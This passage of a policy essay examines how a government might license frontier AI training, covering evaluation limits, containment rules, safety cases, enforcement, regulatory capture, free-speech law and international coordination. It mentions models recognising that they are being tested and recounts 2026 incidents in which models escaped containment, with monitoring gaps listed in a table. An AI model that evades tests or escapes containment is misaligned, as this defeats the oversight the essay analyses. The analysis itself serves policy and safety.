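A law that named a particular test would also go out of date. Understanding AI describes how scores rose on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Progress then stopped because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no developer can honestly get a score much above 93%. If Congress had required a licence for any model that scored 95%, the requirement would never have applied to an honest developer.

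Testers can write harder tests, but this is becoming expensive. METR reported in November 2026 that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. It usually rates a model by the length of task the model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours for public models by the time of the report, doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued for another year, testers would need tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and would have to pay people to do them for comparison.

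Models may also detect that they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this to happen more often as perplexity falls. A good result would then be weaker evidence of safety, though a bad one would still count against the model. Capability tests therefore give a regulator better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one.

### Defining AI that improves AI

Several proposals would ban or delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi helped to write describes it as the point when AI "fully automates AI R&D". This is clear enough for discussion but too narrow for a legal definition, because a company could avoid it by having one person approve each new model without reviewing it. ControlAI's version is too broad. It forbids any use of AI to develop AI, which would include an engineer asking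 a chatbot to find a typo.

A drafter could choose a level in between, such as a cap on the share of research that AI may do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track that share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. But a share of research could mean several things. An AI system might write 95% of a company's code while people choose every experiment, or it might choose the experiments while people write the code. AI writes less of the code in the second case, but people arguably have less control.

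It may be easier to require human oversight than to specify in advance what safe development involves. A rule could require a named person to approve each large training run and to understand what it would change. Kaplan similarly describes the aim as avoiding self-improvement "without human oversight". An inspector could interview the person who approved a run, but it would be hard to prove that they hadn't understood it.

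### Containment rules for today

Containment standards are closer to ready because most do not require predicting what a model will be able to do. OpenAI already follows some, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without a live internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

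A regulator could turn these practices, and some lessons from the 2026 escapes, into rules:

| Possible rule | How an inspector could check it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No route from training or testing systems to the internet | Try to get out, with the help of the developer's strongest model | Flaws that neither people nor that model can find |
| An automatic stop after any outside contact | Stage a false escape and time the response | Contact that the monitor does not recognise |
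| The same isolation at outside testing companies | Inspect the tester before work starts | Partners in countries where the inspector has no authority |
| Two people to authorise any copying of weights | Audit the records and attempt a theft | Staff who work together, and the most capable foreign states |
| A duty to stop a test after a serious alert | Compare past alerts with what staff did | Warnings that looked minor at the time |

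The time limits would need to cover detection as well as the stop itself. In OpenAI's September escape, an alert took up to 15 minutes to go off and three more to reach reviewers. An automatic stop would have saved only the last three minutes.

The airflow in a P3 laboratory works equally well whatever gene a scientist adds to a microbe, but a more capable AI model may be better at finding flaws in the software that contains it. No rule can remove this difference, so isolation that contained last year's model may not contain the next one. OpenAI has its strongest models test the containment continually, which helps, but the model in training may become stronger than the ones that did the testing.

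Regulators would also have to decide which models need the strictest containment. NIH assigns germs to risk groups based on what they have already done to people, but a new model has no such record. The regulator could use compute or perplexity as a rough guide and apply strict rules to every model past a low threshold. Strict rules would burden developers less than refusing permission would, so a mistake in setting the threshold would do less harm.

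Containment only postpones the decision about use. Biologists could study a dangerous virus for years without releasing it, but a company trains a model to use it, usually with access to the internet and customers' files. A perfect record of containment would show little about whether using the model that way was safe.

### Making the developer argue

A safety case has a main claim, an argument for it and evidence for each step. For a training run, the claim might be that no agent can seriously harm anyone outside the company. The developer could support that claim in two independent ways, by showing that agents cannot reach outside systems and by showing that staff would stop them in time if they did.

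OpenAI began to move in this direction in September 2026, eight days after that month's escape. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexities nobody has seen before.

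Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that established safety methods start from a defined system in a defined setting. Nuclear engineers know they must prevent core damage and the release of radioactive material. They can list the failures that might cause either, such as a broken pump, and estimate how likely each one is. A general-purpose model has no fixed setting or purpose, so nobody can start from a complete list of hazards. Khlaaf would have developers define where and how a system will operate before they assess its risks.

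This is a strong objection to a safety case for everything a released model might do, but a weaker one to a safety case for a single training run, which takes place in a known building on known computers. The developer can name hazards such as stolen weights, contact with outside systems and interference with monitoring. The list may be incomplete, but it gives a regulator something definite to examine.

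A safety argument can be wrong even when the setting is known. OpenAI's safety case for the September run, for example, contained a false assumption. The monitoring worked, so a case that relied on both defences would have partly held despite the mistake. A regulator would add most by challenging such assumptions before the run starts, as engineers do in nuclear reviews.

Challenging a safety case takes time and expertise, and one that nobody challenges can do harm. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. The safety case gave commanders confidence they would not otherwise have had.

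### Fixed rules or broad principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific AI law should be. A principle sets a broad aim, such as "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule requires a specific action, such as testing every model for dangerous abilities by a published procedure. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and let developers know what they must do, but they go out of date and encourage developers to follow the wording and neglect the purpose. Principles can last longer and suit cases where the regulator is not sure what developers should do.

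Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising companies closely, and replacing principles with rules as knowledge improves. This advice depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues say that anyone who doubts these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

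The first two assumptions still look sound in 2026, when OpenAI cannot predict what its next models will be able to do. The third is doubtful. Judging a safety case takes more skill than checking whether a cable is unplugged, and few officials have it, so Schuett and colleagues want governments to build expertise urgently. Without that expertise, a company regulated by a principle judges its own compliance. The vague Steamboat Act of 1838 had a similar weakness, but the 1852 Act included a pressure test that any inspector could carry out.

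But Congress could specify that test because engineers knew what it would reveal. AI has equivalents for isolation, shutdown and the protection of weights, so a licence could impose fixed rules on those now. For the danger of the model itself, a regulator could currently only set a principle, such as keeping the risk to outsiders very low, and require a safety case. Schuett and colleagues allow for such a mixture, since they accept that some requirements should be more detailed than others and that some could be rules from the start.

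The numbers in the rules should be the easiest part to change. France kept its formula for boiler walls for 37 years, but a compute threshold may be out of date in two. A statute could require the regulator to review its thresholds every six months and publish its reasons for any change. Developers would lose some certainty, but they could still find out before each training run which rules applied.

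## Could a licensing rule be enforced, fairly and lawfully?

A regulator can apply a threshold only to the training runs it knows about, and a training run is harder to inspect than a boiler or a laboratory because it is a calculation. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argued that an AI licence would be particularly easy to evade because the designs of many sophisticated systems were public, the software for training them was free, and the United States would struggle to stop unlicensed developers abroad.

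### Finding a training run

The calculation still needs hardware, which is hard to hide for a frontier model. The table is based on an assumed 90-day run on H100 chips at 40% of their top speed, with 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment.

| Size of the run | Chips | Electricity | American homes that use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 37,000 |
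| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 3,700 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | 370 |

The local power company and the chipmaker would both know about a site that could handle the largest of these runs. The middle one would fit in part of an ordinary commercial data centre, and the smallest in a large room. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so all these figures fall over time.

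Few companies train frontier models, and most of those companies are well known. Smith thought the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 order could help the Commerce Department identify others. The order also called for rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. It has since been revoked, so Congress would have to create similar duties by statute.

A cloud company knows who rented 30,000 chips and for how long, but it may not know what they are computing. A developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report it. The most likely violation may therefore be an unapproved run in a data centre that the regulator already knows about. If a company has 500,000 chips, a three-month run on 32,000 of them would use 6.4% of its capacity during that time, and managers could record it as a series of small experiments. To catch this, an inspector would need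 detailed records of what the chips were doing. Staff who reported that records were false would also need legal protection.

Falling costs make detection harder. Guha and colleagues mention ThirdAI, a company that claimed in 2023 to have matched GPT-2 XL with 160 times less computation and no specialised AI chips. That model was four years old by then, so the example concerns abilities that were no longer at the frontier. A regulator might reliably detect the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but miss those who reach it much later and more cheaply.

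Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model on computers on three continents, using roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in several proposals. The run showed that the method works, but not that anyone could train a frontier model this way without being noticed.

Open weights are a bigger problem, because someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to repeat the expensive original training. Suppose a foreign company publishes a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and a criminal group gives it 1% more training to make it better at hacking. The group would need about 32 chips for 90 days. A law could count the original operations towards the threshold, which would make the extra training illegal without a licence, but an inspector would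 have little chance of finding 32 chips. A licensing rule can stop a domestic developer from creating or publishing such a model, but it does little about copies already in circulation.

### Could officials do the job?

For any proposal to regulate AI, Guha and colleagues ask whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether a government agency could carry them out. They doubt that licensing meets either condition. Crash tests work because engineers know what real crashes are like, but a general-purpose model has no comparable standard case to test, and developers keep updating it.

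The FDA has already had to consider how to regulate updates. By October 2022, it had cleared more than 500 medical devices that use AI and was exploring plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. An AI regulator could do the same for routine updates, though a developer cannot describe in advance an ability it does not expect.

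The government would also need to recruit experts who can earn far more in industry. Unqualified inspectors weakened the Steamboat Act of 1838. AI licensing may need only a small number of experts. If 30 training runs a year needed a licence, and each application occupied ten specialists for two months, the reviews would take 50 full-time specialists, compared with the NRC's staff of nearly 3,000 in 2024. But Guha and colleagues warn that the number of models meeting the criteria is likely to grow. If the threshold came to cover 1,000 runs a year, the same reviews would take almost 1,700 specialists.

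Smith considers giving the job of licensing to the Commerce Department, which runs export controls on advanced chips, to the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets, or to a new agency, which could concentrate on AI alone. Guha and colleagues oppose a new "super-regulator" because at least eight agencies already have some authority over AI, and a new one might duplicate their work or hire away their experts. This objection applies more strongly to rules on the use of AI in medicine or banking than to a training licence, since none of those agencies now supervises training.

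Smith thinks speed may be the regulator's most important quality, but recent experience suggests that regulators may not act quickly. Khan notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks, and that four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

Guha and colleagues also suspect that licences may address the wrong problem. In 2010 scientists created a bacterium with a synthetic genome, which led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would make bioweapons at home, but the predicted disasters did not follow. When students reported in 2023 that chatbots had helped them plan a pandemic, Guha and colleagues found much of the same information on Wikipedia. They suggested that stricter control of laboratories and DNA suppliers might do more good. Their comparison is of little use for judging today's models,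 and better control of DNA would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Still, they were right that a government should compare a licence with cheaper measures aimed at the same danger.

They recommend starting with reports of harmful incidents and outside audits, both of which demand less of the government than licensing.

### Who would gain from a licence?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Licensing gives established companies an obvious opportunity to do this, because they can afford compliance costs that smaller competitors can't. A cost of $10 million a year, for example, would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million.

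Evidence from other industries partly supports the fear. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a greater chance that a state will license health occupations. In medicine and plumbing, licensing combined with racist admission policies to exclude many black Americans. Yet licensing also improved the quality of service in previously unregulated health occupations, so a rule can help the public as well as those who lobbied for it. Guha and colleagues also cite an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $985 million. That figure is weaker evidence, because it includes research that a company would have to do under any rules.

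Amodei's proposals in 2026 revived the accusation of regulatory capture. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that after the September essay Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits, and Sacks dismissed Amodei's latest plan as "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

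Some critics who want strict regulation distrust the companies just as much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objects to letting the industry police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

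In a social media reply to an investor, Amodei called the choice between regulation by a chosen few and wide distribution of AI a false one. Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley tends to see regulation as a way of concentrating power, whereas many people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power.

A direct answer to Sacks is that a company's request for regulation is weak evidence of its motives. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. A sincere company would therefore have good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, but so would an insincere one that was ahead. It is more useful to look at who would bear the rule's costs.

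Anthropic's June framework would place most of its obligations on Anthropic and its largest competitors, because it exempts developers below its financial thresholds. This counts against the charge that the framework is meant to crush start-ups. Anthropic could still benefit if officials based the detailed standards on its existing practices, or if a fast-growing rival had to meet all the standards as soon as it crossed a threshold.

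The boiler code may have saved many lives, but its authority also allowed a company to misuse it in this way against a competitor. In 1971 a small firm called Hydrolevel began to win business from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the relevant rule. The executive and the subcommittee's chairman arranged for ASME to send a letter implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to put off customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law.

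### Rules against capture

A narrow licensing rule protects small developers, but its definition of who is covered has to change as the technology does. An article in Lawfare criticises state and federal bills for treating AI as static and uniform, and warns that their definitions may not fit future models. A law could instead exempt small developers by revenue or spending and let the regulator revise the technical definition.

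Rules about fees may matter more. Guha and colleagues favour paying auditors from a common fund and restricting the other services they can sell to the companies they audit. They cite an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues that tested a similar idea on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team check some of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment cannot show which of these changes mattered most, because it made them all at once, but it is much better evidence than anecdotes about corrupt inspectors.

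Under Anthropic's June framework, which accompanied Amodei's essay, each developer would hire its own independent evaluator. The government and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough money and access. The Gujarat results suggest having the government assign the evaluator instead. Guha and colleagues would add a body to supervise the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

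### Is building a model a form of speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. If building an AI model counts as speech, developers could challenge a licensing rule as a prior restraint.

The best-known precedent concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed such software as a weapon and required an export licence to publish it online, where foreigners could read it. Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that the source code, the version programmers write and read, was speech, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. Two of three appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew their decision so that a larger panel could rehear the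 case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but does not bind other courts.

Mark and Scher think the courts protected Snuffle because Bernstein was using it to communicate with other researchers, not because all software is speech. They expect courts to treat some parts of an AI system differently from others.

| What the government might restrict | Would the First Amendment probably protect it? | Reason |
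|---|---|---|
| Training algorithms | Yes, though perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university | People write them, read them and discuss them |
| Weights | No | They are up to trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and people do not use them to exchange ideas |
| A model's outputs | Yes, as the speech of the person using the model | The user intends to express something, and other people have a right to receive it |
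| Research findings | Yes | Courts have long protected academic freedom |

This reasoning supports a training licence, which would restrict the production of weights but leave engineers free to publish their algorithms. Opponents can reply that the weights cannot be separated from the outputs, since the weights determine what the model writes. They might also cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The tax did not depend on what the papers printed, but it singled out the press, and an exemption meant that only a few large publishers paid it. A compute threshold that covered only a few developers might look similar, although the government could argue that AI models pose dangers that paper and ink do not.

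Even if development is speech, Mark and Scher think a carefully written licence could survive. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set conditions for licensing speech. Under that case and later ones, the standards must be clear, the government must decide promptly and justify any refusal, and a court must be able to review the decision. ControlAI's scheme sets no deadline for decisions and requires the developer to prove that its system is safe, so it would probably fail at least two of these tests.

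Courts do not demand all these safeguards when a rule is content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what the speaker wants to say. In 2002 the Supreme Court relied on this distinction to let Chicago require permits for large gatherings in its parks. A rule requiring developers to isolate their training systems from the internet would probably count as content-neutral, in which case the government would need to show only that the rule was substantially related to an important interest.

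A requirement that models refuse to explain how to make biological weapons is harder to defend, because it depends on the content of the answer. The government would have to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass that test. Mark and Scher still think the requirement has a good chance of being upheld. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist organisations, even as applied to people who wanted to teach two of them peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack.

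Rules that keep research secret would be the hardest to enforce lawfully. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, it lost because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another paper printed similar information. The limits on pretraining algorithm research that Larsen and colleagues suggest could face the Pentagon Papers test if they stopped scientists from publishing. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The attacks of 2026 give the government better evidence of danger, though of break-ins rather than catastrophe.

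Courts have often let governments regulate what software does. They have upheld restrictions on code for making untraceable guns and a rule requiring sellers of an automated trading program to register with a federal agency. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech, so any licensing rule would probably face years of litigation.

### What Congress would have to authorise

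No federal agency has the power to license AI training in general, and an executive order creating that power would be legally vulnerable. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power-station rules in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

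Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information from industry and require companies to fill defence orders first. Mark and Scher think a president might use the Act to make cloud companies report large training runs. They doubt it could support restrictions on models, because Congress wrote it to increase the supply of things the country needs.

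A licensing statute would have to explicitly require developers to get permission before training, and empower the agency to define which runs are covered, inspect data centres, stop a run and punish violations. It should include a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. A company that holds a licence may have a constitutional right to a hearing before losing it, so Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify when a developer's entitlement begins. An emergency power could let officials stop a dangerous run and hold the hearing soon afterwards.

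Ordinary procedure would make the rules hard to keep up to date. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. At that pace, an agency that had to revise its compute threshold every six months could not finish one revision before the next was due. Congress could solve this by exempting threshold changes from White House review and shortening the comment period. Judges could still strike down a threshold if the agency had no reasonable explanation for it.

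### If only one country requires a licence

The most common political objection is that a licence would drive AI development abroad, particularly to China. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the demand to give up safety rules for the sake of the AI race. It argues that this demand rests on three assumptions: that a technological lead will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

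Abiri argues against the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures come from a ranking in which people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, so they may not reflect differences in the models' ability to hack or do scientific research. If leads do disappear within months, deregulation gives little lasting advantage, but a country that stops for a year could also fall behind.

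Abiri points to studies of environmental regulation, which have generally found small effects on competitiveness. But those rules usually limit pollution from factories and seldom make companies wait for permission to start research. Abiri argues more convincingly that unclear law can also deter investment.

The history of gene technology supports that point. In 1984 the German company Hoechst applied to make insulin with modified bacteria in Frankfurt. Opponents went to court, and in 1989 judges halted the project because Germany had no statute covering such plants. Production did not begin until 1998. BASF, another German company, put a biotechnology research centre in Massachusetts, partly because of opposition at home. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had regulated recombinant DNA by law since 1977, attracted the biotechnology company Biogen in 1982 and became one of the industry's main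 centres. Research can move abroad, but these companies seem to have feared hostility and uncertainty more than a known set of rules. The Cambridge rules were also fairly cheap to follow, which an AI licence might not be.

Abiri responds to the third assumption by arguing that speed without safeguards gives adversaries powerful tools and makes it more likely that someone will build AI nobody can control. This is a good reason to require strong security, since a stolen model helps a rival catch up, but it does not show that one country would be safer if it paused while others continued.

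### How safety rules have crossed borders

Boiler rules spread mainly through trade. Canadian provinces built their requirements around the ASME code, and foreign manufacturers adopted it to sell to American customers. ASME began certifying factories outside North America only in 1972, when it settled a US Justice Department antitrust case. Europe kept its own standards, so a manufacturer that sells on both continents may have to satisfy two systems.

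Rules on recombinant DNA spread first among scientists. Researchers from several countries had attended Asilomar, and many governments adapted the NIH Guidelines or wrote similar ones within a few years. The European Community issued binding directives in 1990. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000, covers the movement of living modified organisms across borders, but the United States has never joined it.

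Neither set of rules needed a global agreement to start working. A country with poor boiler laws mostly endangered its own people, so others could wait for it to improve. Waiting is riskier with AI because an agent or a stolen model can cross a border in seconds. A country with a large market could still use trade to gain some influence. The United States, for example, could bar foreign companies from selling models there unless they had met American standards during training. That would give companies that wanted American customers a reason to comply, but it wouldn't affect a foreign army or a developer that gave its weights away.

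Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The controls may slow China's developers and make large foreign training runs easier to find, but they give Chinese leaders a reason to doubt American intentions. The White House announced an incident hotline with China when President Xi visited in September 2026. A hotline can help after something has gone wrong, but it does not let either country check what the other is training.

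Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

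Britain's proposal is broader. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain is asking other countries to accept commitments that it has not yet put into its own law.
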